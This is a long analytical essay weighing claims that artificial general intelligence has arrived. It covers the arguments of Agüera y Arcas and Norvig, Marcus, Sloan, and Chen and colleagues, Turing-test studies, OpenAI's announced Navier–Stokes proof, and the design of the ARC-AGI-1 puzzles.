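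Instructability is the most important of the five kinds of generality. A user can describe a new task in a prompt, with or without examples, and the model attempts it. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "rich" and "poor". The essay calls this in-context learning, and says that it extends a model's range from what was in the training data to anything a person can describe. The other four kinds are topics, languages, tasks and modalities. A model can discuss any topic that people have written about online, in dozens of languages, because its training text was that broad. Its tasks range from summarising to customer support. The claim about modalities (images, sound, robot sensors) is partly hypothetical, since the essay says that models can "in principle" handle any of them.

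Within days, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) that many inventions have uses their makers never planned. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, and people now use them to train neural networks. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and people now shop on it, but nobody calls either invention an AGI.

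Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can answer that somebody had to write new software for each of those uses, while a chatbot's user only has to describe the task. That seems a real difference, but it also means that unplanned usefulness can't be what makes a system an AGI, or any general-purpose computer would be one. Their case depends on instructability, and therefore on how well the models carry out instructions that are new to them. The Princeton cipher experiments, published the month before, had shown that GPT-4 could decode familiar alphabet shifts but failed at unfamiliar ones that were just as simple.

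### Were the models competent?

The essay's boldest claim is that the models are competent at nearly every information task humans can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in natural language and performance can be measured. Marcus called this "just obviously not so". The models of 2023 could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and they invented facts when writing biographies. Marcus wrote that his nine-year-old was better at five-digit multiplication.

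Multiplication meets all of the essay's conditions, so the sentence was false in 2023. The essay partly conceded this by listing arithmetic mistakes and made-up court cases among the models' flaws. It also warned that a model could pass a law or medical exam without being qualified to practise, because developers often tune the training to the kind of question on the test.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that offers a more interesting defence. It concerns tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer. On five-digit arithmetic, small models score zero, but past some size models suddenly get most problems right. If the test includes shorter sums and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise gradually with size. A model that fails at multiplication may therefore be partway to learning it. But this defence makes it harder to say when AGI arrived.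 If general intelligence is continuous, somebody has to choose how much of it is enough, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never did. They wrote that it needs a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", but their title, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", amounts to a yes.

Marcus did have criteria for AGI, which he had worked out the year before in consultation with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, and they included reliability. When he asked Legg about the essay, he took the polite reply as agreement that it had lowered the standard. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later argued at more length that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence" across many environments and tasks, which requires both breadth and competence. So the word's original meaning only partly supports the claim that generality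 is enough.

Language models' specific mistakes have proved to be poor evidence of permanent limits. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* is a forum post that follows his lists of failures over the years. In January 2020, Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and concluded that it was time to invest in other approaches. Two years later, GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Later models can also do five-digit multiplication. These improvements don't show that the 2023 models were competent.

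### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 American machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Unlike its predecessor, the Differential Analyzer, ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to a condition. Later computers were faster, had more memory and broke down less often, but did the same kind of thing.

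The comparison works for ENIAC because computer scientists know which property made it general. A machine with ENIAC's kinds of instructions and enough memory and time can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. There is no equivalent result for intelligence, so nobody can show that the language models of 2023 lacked only speed, memory and reliability. If AGI needs some further ingredient, those models may turn out to be more like the Differential Analyzer than ENIAC.

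Marcus raised the same objection: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route." He suggested that AGI might depend on planning with a detailed model of the world that the system keeps up to date, and cited Subbarao Kambhampati's work on how badly language models plan. By the same reasoning, Marcus can't know that the route includes "a few paradigm shifts", though he only called that more likely. The evidence since then is mixed. Reasoning models are still language models, yet they fixed much of the bad arithmetic, which fits the ENIAC comparison. Lasting learning from experience, which Bubeck had also found missing, is a better candidate for the missing ingredient.

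Another of Marcus's arguments is weak. He reasoned that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, and observed that engineers working on robotics or game playing mostly used other methods. But a general intelligence can still have reason to use specialized tools, as people do when they use calculators.

### Why people refuse the label

The essay gives four reasons for the reluctance to call these models AGI: healthy scepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first is a direct objection to the evidence, and the authors largely share it. The others are mainly about the sceptics' motives, but a researcher attached to a rival theory can still be right that a model cannot multiply. Marcus found the discussion condescending.

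The discussion of rival theories contains a better argument. Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky have held that systems like these have built-in defects, and Marcus thinks that robust AI will need machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask whether any such criticism is prescriptive or empirical. A prescriptive critic demands that an AGI be built a certain way even if it passes every test, while an empirical critic predicts that a system not built that way will fail some of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism, and say that a system defeats an empirical one by passing "a well-constructed test".

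This is a fair way to sort objections, and it explains why they set consciousness aside, because a model's measured competence is the same whether or not the model is conscious. It settles less than they hoped, because the conclusion then depends on which tests are well constructed. They also argued that neural networks can learn to approximate any function a computer can compute. Multiplication is such a function, and the models of 2023 had not learned it, so what a network could learn in theory doesn't show what a given model has learned.

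### The calculator and the early language model

The essay's first premise can be tested on Musser's two examples, the pocket calculator and the clumsy early language model. Most people would deny that the calculator is an AGI, but the language model is harder to classify.

Generality alone can't be enough, as Morris and colleagues also held. A program that answered every request with random words would accept any task in any language, and it would be worthless. Some competence has to come with the breadth, and the 2007 definition of intelligence by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, has a precise way to combine them. It gives an agent π the score

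Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V is how much reward the agent can expect there, and K measures how complex the environment is, so that simple ones count for more. A calculator earns almost nothing because it does well in so few environments. A clumsy generalist collects a little in many. But the score rises smoothly, and the formula contains no line above which an agent is an AGI.

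A four-year-old can attempt most things but does them badly, and people still call the child intelligent. The description is apt because the child will improve with practice, whereas a language model's knowledge is fixed after training. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* mentions Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a machine would have to go through college as a student does. Language models failed it because they couldn't keep learning. In-context learning is a partial answer, since a model can learn a task from a few examples, but it retains what it learned only while the examples remain in its context.

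A general system that performs poorly has some claim to be called AGI if it can improve by itself. The models of 2023 instead improved when their developers trained new ones. *AGI is Here*, a forum post about later models, uses the phrase "minimum viable AGI" for a system that is just general enough to count, without the continuous learning or robot body that people had expected. The label is honest, and using it means accepting most of what the critics argue.

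### Is language enough?

By September 2026 Agüera y Arcas had sharpened his case. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class of problems when a method for solving it would also solve all the others. His idea is that a system must learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, even though the task looks narrow. For example, a model that can complete a sentence about why the ice in a glass melted has to connect ice with heat. Once a model has mastered language, people can ask it for anything, and it can call on other programs where it is weak.

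Human brains seem to be a counterexample, because people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities don't separate cleanly. The Scientific American article on building intelligent machines describes models that come closer to such a separation. They had "formal competence", meaning that they could parse any sentence and answer in fluent English, but were bad at much of the other thinking that daily life requires. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher said in the article that nobody should expect them to think.

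Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as mastering language. If fluency is enough, GPT-4 had mastered language in 2023, but it still got simple sums wrong. If mastery means continuing every text correctly, including proofs and chess games, then it includes the ability to do nearly everything by definition, and no model has achieved it. The claim is substantial only if it means something in between, that better language prediction keeps bringing other abilities with it. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are evidence for that. The gains since 2024 are weaker evidence, because developers added a reasoning stage and a lot of additional training, and models without that stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026.

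### Originality and the cost of learning

Goertzel has said that several models lack creativity, and he was saying so before Astra. In an essay covered by TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*, he called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" and said it was useful for his research papers, but denied that it had any creative or inventive spark. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That alone is no objection to calling Astra AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions, so his case rests on the missing creativity.

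That part has become harder to defend. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that AGI has arrived but accept that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. Bubeck said in 2023 that such a proof would remove all ambiguity. Goertzel could answer that a model may solve an open problem by combining known techniques, without inventing a new idea. But most published mathematics also combines known techniques, and a definition of general intelligence that required more would exclude nearly everyone.

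Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. It would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less. Taken literally, no human meets this standard, and it describes superintelligence rather than AGI. A more modest version would require only that a machine learn about as efficiently as people do.

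Comparing how much data models and people learn from is still tricky. In an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), Yann LeCun, another critic of language models, estimated that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) at about three bytes each, which he rounded to 100 terabytes. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through the optic nerves, at about two megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI. His figures also undercut the simple complaint that models need far more data than people, at least in raw bytes.

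Language models train on trillions of words, far more than any child hears. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than the models. People keep this advantage when they learn new skills later in life. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of Florida, where a learner driver needs 50 supervised hours. Bach's objection is empirical in Agüera y Arcas's own sense, though Agüera y Arcas could call it prescriptive because it concerns how a system acquired its abilities. Slow learning has effects that a test can detect, since a system that needs thousands of examples will fail at a job that offers only ten.

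### Robin Sloan's plain reading

Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, reached the same conclusion as the Noema essay with a shorter argument. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, published in January, Sloan (2026) proposed reading the term "artificial general intelligence" plainly. He argued that its key word is "general" and that language models are the first AI systems to which that word applies. He dated the arrival of AGI to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, which he described as showing that one model outperformed specialised ones on a wide range of language tasks. That overstates the result, since the researchers reported that GPT-3 sometimes matched the specialised models and only occasionally beat them.

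Sloan was sure that if someone travelled back to 2020 with a laptop connected to the models of 2026, the GPT-3 researchers would say "This is obviously AGI!" Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has come close to confirming this. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he said that he would probably have called today's models AGI had he seen them seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. First impressions are evidence of how people used the word, but months of use could reveal gaps that a researcher would miss on the first day.

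Sloan knew about the gaps, and distinguished the "immediate" generality of a model, which can respond to almost anything right away, from the "eventual" generality of a diligent person, who may start badly but eventually succeeds. He thought the difference did not matter for the label, and proposed a rule that anyone who has begun "parsing different flavors of generality" is already dealing with AGI. This rule assumes what he needs to prove. Goertzel's college test requires eventual generality, which is a large part of what people admire in each other's intelligence. A plain reading of "artificial general intelligence" should also account for the word "intelligence".

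He also stated a political motive. He thought companies could keep asking for more money and electricity as long as AGI stayed just out of reach, so he wanted the public to announce its arrival, congratulate the industry and ask "what now?" Eight months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

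## The argument from human-level behaviour

A month after Sloan's essay, *Nature* published a more methodical case for the same conclusion. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models have general intelligence because they do the things that lead us to credit other people with it. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, Leon Bergen is a linguist, and David Danks works across data science, philosophy and policy. They discussed the question for about a year, according to Erika Johnson, who described the project for the University of California. *Nature* invited the article as a Comment, an opinion piece that is not peer-reviewed.

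Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had put breadth first and expected quality to follow. Chen and colleagues ask for both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within those domains.

### Standards taken from people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. They give no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set aside the view, held by some people, that even humans lack general intelligence.

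If people are the standard, general intelligence can't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of everything, since nobody has that. A system need not have a mind like ours, because the human brain is only one possible design. Nor does it have to surpass humans, which would make it a superintelligence. Chen summarised the argument for Johnson by saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current [large language models] do too."

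The argument depends largely on what it means to match an "individual". A model that only has to match one person may already cover more subjects than anyone alive. Having to match number theorists at number theory and lawyers at law is closer to the standard in OpenAI's Charter. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor complained that Chen and colleagues chose the lower standard when it suited them. He would expect far more of models because they have data, memory and energy that no person has. He compared their success to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. The complaint holds if the extra resources make up for a missing ability, for instance if recall stands in for reasoning. But resources alone don't disqualify a model, just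 as an unusually good memory doesn't make a person less intelligent.

Daniel Story raised a different problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias", pointing out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. But their own definition is about what humans can do, and humans can control their limbs. Chen and colleagues could fix this by stating that motor skills are not cognitive, as Hendrycks and Morris and their colleagues do when they leave physical tasks out. In the same thread, Will Conner gave a version of the objection that this fix would not answer. He understands the demand for a body as a demand that an intelligent system receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Coding agents already do some of this when they run a program,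 read the error and try again.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues don't look for a single decisive test. They sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty, which Johnson describes as follows:

| Tier | What it takes | Verdict of Chen and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | basic literacy, adequate conversation | met |
| Expert | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, competent creative and practical reasoning | met |
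| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | not claimed |

Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, because few humans reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

The step from this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. We talk to a colleague, watch her solve problems, and conclude without looking inside her head that she is intelligent, because nothing else explains her behaviour as well. Chen and colleagues hold that the same inference applies to a machine that behaves the same way, and that refusing to make it is a double standard.

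### Five minutes of chat

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test tier also came from San Diego, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Comment). Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who could not tell the two apart would choose the program about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games.

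Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, it won 36% of the time. The model and, presumably, whatever intelligence it had were the same in both conditions. The experimenters had worked out which sort of person a judge would find convincing and described that person to the model. This counts against the defence that the prompt only explained the game, which the human participants also understood.

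A score well above 50% is also odd as a measure of humanlike intelligence, because a machine cannot be more human than a person. It suggests that the judges had a mistaken picture of how people type, and that the character fitted this picture better than the real participants did. The judges had some skill, since they usually recognised the chatbot Eliza, but even Eliza won 23% of its games. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who published a reply to the Comment in Nature, mention Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot said to have passed the test by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

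Five minutes of chat can show that a model follows a conversation, keeps up a character and writes in a particular style. That is enough for "adequate conversation", so models meet the tier as Chen and colleagues define it. Five minutes is too short to show whether a model can learn a job, stay reliable over a long task or notice its own mistakes. Their case therefore depends mainly on the expert tier and their answers to objections.

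### Objections and the answers to them

Chen and colleagues discuss ten objections. The oldest is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Olympiad results count against this, because examiners try to set problems that nobody has published. A contributor to Leiter Reports restated the objection in statistical terms, saying that such models can interpolate between examples but break down when they extrapolate beyond them. He saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. Another contributor answered that the distinction is hard to apply to data as varied as text, because almost every new input lies outside the examples. Seven months later, OpenAI announced an original proof of a famous problem, and mathematicians believe the proof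 is correct. The claim that language models *must* fail on new problems is no longer tenable. However, a single success does not refute the weaker claim that they fail more often on unfamiliar problems, which McCoy and colleagues demonstrated with ciphers.

Critics also say that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment that they don't address. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching Chinese symbols to others. He could answer perfectly, even about what would happen if things were different, without understanding a word. This may not trouble someone who cares only about what a system can do, but Chen and colleagues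 settle by definition a question that a critic like Searle wants to argue about.

The argument also requires the models to pass tests of human-level behaviour, and they have failed some. In Ullman's popcorn stories, GPT-3.5 had to say, in effect, what Sam would believe if the bag were transparent, and it got that wrong. A contributor to Leiter Reports described a similar failure in 2026. Gary Smith, a statistician, had asked the leading models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew a good possum but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" attached to a foot. Another contributor, who builds image-recognition systems, blamed the way developers attach image components to language models and expected them to fix it within one to three years. If he is right, the possum is evidence about image generation, and a fairer test would ask the questions in words.

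On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user starts them. They deny that this matters, comparing the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations, and said he would have pressed a student for much more argument. A contributor to Leiter Reports argued for this view on the grounds that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If a user always does that, the contributor argued, the "general" part of the intelligence belongs to the user.

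This is the most serious objection because it can be stated in terms of Chen and colleagues' own definition. Deciding what to do next looks like a cognitive task, and one that people do all day. The gap may not be permanent. Another participant in the Leiter thread noted that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. He thought companies withhold more independent goals as a product choice, since a model that invented its own would be a safety risk. But whatever the reason, a system that pursues only the goals it is given does less than a person does.

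The answer to the objection about learning is weaker. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but most people would bet on the faster learner at a new game, and ARC Prize's definition of intelligence is based on that intuition. Elisa Freschi, writing on Daily Nous, thought the easiest explanation was that a baby recognises patterns whereas a model succeeds through sheer quantity of data. David Duffy replied that learning from less data doesn't show that the two processes are incommensurable.

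A final objection is that models invent facts. Chen and colleagues answer that such "hallucinations" are becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. Freschi objected that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter noted that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is shaky, and would probably make her errors there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that people and language models often reached the same verdicts when they judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the prompt flagged the uncertainty. The comparison with human error therefore excuses models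 for making mistakes, but not for failing to notice when a mistake is likely.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He argued that an enormous look-up table storing a suitable reply to every possible conversation could handle any task that works through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't simply be a matter of producing the right output. Maudlin agreed that we infer other people's intelligence as the best explanation of their behaviour, but said that such an inference has to take account of everything we know, including the fact that the other person is a human being with a normal brain. He compared it to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A glance is enough in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing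 fakes and that we might be holding one.

Bayes' rule makes the point precise. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and B the behaviour we observe. Then

P(G | B) / P(not G | B) = [P(B | G) / P(B | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)].

The odds that an unassisted person has general intelligence are high even before considering the evidence. A good legal analysis is also strong evidence of it, because an unintelligent person could hardly write one. A language model starts with lower odds, and its training on a vast number of legal analyses makes a good one less surprising even if it has no general intelligence. The same rule can therefore lead to different conclusions about the two.

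That answers the accusation of bias, but it doesn't show that the models lack intelligence. The look-up table proves that output can't *define* intelligence, but Chen and colleagues mostly use output as evidence of it. The table's size matters to whether output is good evidence. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual machine works that way, and one that answers a huge variety of new questions must be working the answers out somehow. Maudlin calls the size irrelevant, and adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system producing generally good output can be much smaller. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

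In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection, that Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes. Vannacci thinks only the human is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising word prediction. He says this is enough to explain their output without any mention of understanding. On his view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

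No computer program could meet Vannacci's condition, because the steps a program carries out account for everything it does, although he says he doesn't think AGI is impossible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of cells firing, people would fail the test too, but they would still be intelligent. An answer can be correctly explained both by low-level processes and by an understanding of the question.

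It is also not clear that "word prediction" explains much. The term describes what developers trained the models to do, not how a model gets a particular proof right. A contributor to Leiter Reports pointed out that developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" and that there is no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

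Vannacci would have a stronger case if he asked for evidence about particular behaviours. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers after researchers had removed key information from the question, and then became unstable after minor changes. The models can't have reached those answers by reasoning about the missing information. Such evidence lowers the value of the original score, whatever one thinks about minds and machines in general. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do so with new photographs. Nobody concludes from this generalisation that the pigeons could reason about people.

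The philosopher Edward Feser has objected that the argument begs the question of what intelligence is. That seems too harsh for the tiers of evidence, which someone with almost any view of intelligence could find relevant. The objection is fairer when applied to some of the replies to objections. A person who says that a world model consists in correct predictions, or that an oracle is intelligent because its answers are accurate, has already decided that intelligence is a matter of performance. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* calls this the "functionalist" view. It instead describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, an impulse to raise and resolve doubt, while allowing that readers may describe it differently. On that description, good answers are only a sign of intelligence, so a reader who accepts it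 will find the Comment unconvincing, and more good answers will help only a little.

### Whether there is one thing to measure

Magnus (2026), in *Turing cycles*, thought that some details of the argument were wrong but that the question itself was the bigger problem. He called human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and warned that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people come to treat such a collection as one thing. On this view, the answer to the question in the Comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. He also objected to replacing "general intelligence" with "AGI", because the name brings to mind science-fiction robots even when an author has carefully separated general intelligence from superintelligence.

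Chen and colleagues admit that their threshold is vague, but this doesn't answer Magnus, who doubts that intelligence has a single scale. "Tall" is also vague, but people can still be ranked by height. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the University of California, Riverside, develops a view similar to Magnus's. It contrasts "familiar" intelligence with "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and can follow a superhuman insight with an error that few people would make. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices.

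Alan Turing showed that one machine, given a description of any other computing machine, can do whatever that machine does. Kenny Easwaran suspects that people have confused this universality of computation with whatever sort of intelligence humans have. He considers Legg and Hutter's formula the strongest attempt at a universal measure of intelligence, but doubts that any way of weighting its environments is objectively correct, and changing the weights changes which agent ranks highest. He accepts that people are more general than thermostats and most bacteria, but thinks that many animals, some neural networks, and even corporations and Wikipedia have ranges of ability too different from ours for anyone to rank them against us.

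This objection best fits the evidence on language models so far, including that they solve olympiad problems and mislabel possums. It weakens Chen and colleagues' case less than one might expect, because they could give up the single scale and say that the models now do most of a long list of things that used to require a person. That claim would be less exciting, but a reader could check it item by item.

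### The 2026 proofs and the superhuman tier

When the Comment appeared, the mathematical evidence was modest. AI systems had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Leiter Reports quotes a paper from that month by a team that had worked on them. Several solutions that others had announced as new, to problems 1026, 397, 333 and 281, were already in the literature, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another problem. The team wrote that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions they had answered, but that experts' time was scarce. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that such results come mainly from rapid search and recombination of existing techniques.

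On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, which it said an internal system had produced, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that smooth three-dimensional motion can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had not known for some 90 years whether such a breakdown was possible. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the example as a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution, and people had previously solved only one of its seven prize problems.

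According to OpenAI, as reported by International Business Times, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem concerning the Euler equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes and produced a proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI and in 2023 had named such a proof as the decisive evidence, called the result "a spectacular culmination of the arc we have seen over the past twelve months".

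Of OpenAI's claims, the proof has the most outside confirmation. OpenAI published the Lean code, so other people can rerun the check. Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the Clay problem. International Business Times reported just after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct. That is strong informal support, but not formal acceptance. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

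There is much less evidence for the account of how the agents found the proof. The number of agents, the hours and the absence of human help are OpenAI's own claims about an unreleased system, and outsiders can't repeat the run. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations, but said it began the effort on 1 September after hearing that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern a version of the Euler equations, and OpenAI recognises their priority on it. Even a false rumour of this sort can help a team by leading it to think the time is right to try. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed this would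 be the next prize problem to be solved.

Whether the proof reaches the superhuman tier depends on what makes a breakthrough revolutionary. It easily qualifies by difficulty and fame, since very few people ever solve a problem of this rank. But mathematicians usually value such a proof for the methods it gives them, and early reports on this point are unfavourable. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans", although he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster said that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably yield a new toolkit for complicated fluids and better models of turbulence, but nobody had yet found such a toolkit in the 166 pages.

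Chen and colleagues compared individual people with the language models that anyone could use in February, but the proof came from ten thousand agents exchanging millions of messages, which are more like a research institute. An institute can be brilliant at mathematics even if none of its members are, so the proof is better evidence about the whole system than about the intelligence of one model. It also does not answer the objection about agency, because people at OpenAI chose the problem and when to attempt it. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can only repeat what their training data already contained, unless that data included the missing steps, which nobody has shown.

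## OpenAI's o3 and the first ARC-AGI test

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test to reduce doubts about whether an AI system had already seen the answers. He published a set of hand-made puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with a paper on how to measure intelligence. Language models did badly on it for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did well, and Fortune (2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether the company had achieved AGI.

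### How the puzzles work

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within two attempts. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. People see the colours, but testers normally give language models the same grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour. Here is an invented task in that format, much smaller than a real one, with 0 as the empty background:

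```
          input      output

pair 1    0 3 0      0 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 6      0 3 6

pair 2    4 0 0      0 0 0
          0 0 2      4 0 0
          8 0 0      8 0 2

test      0 9 7      ? ? ?
          1 0 0      ? ? ?
          0 5 0      ? ? ?
```

In pair 1, the 3 drops from the top row to the bottom, and the 6 stays in the bottom row. The rule could be that every square moves to the bottom row, or that every square falls until something stops it. In pair 2, the 4 stops in the middle row, on top of the 8, so squares fall and stack. In the test grid, the 1 and the 7 fall to the bottom, the 5 stays where it is, and the 9 lands on the 5. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 0 9 0 and 1 5 7.

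Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks, each with a different rule, so learning that squares fall in one task doesn't help with another about symmetry. The tasks require no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which children usually have before the age of four. A model trained on vast amounts of internet text should therefore have little advantage over a child. The design follows from Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, since a model can't substitute practice for learning if it can't practise the rules in advance.

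He published 400 tasks for training and 400 somewhat harder ones for evaluation. Another 100 private tasks determine the competition results, and entrants' programs run on the organisers' servers without internet access. In mid-2024 ARC Prize added the Semi-Private set, 100 unpublished tasks for testing models like OpenAI's that run only on their owner's computers. Testers have to send those tasks to the company, so they could leak.

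The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists weaknesses in the test's design. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute force, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. Nearly half of the tasks may therefore not need the kind of reasoning Chollet wanted to measure. Four competitions also used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks.

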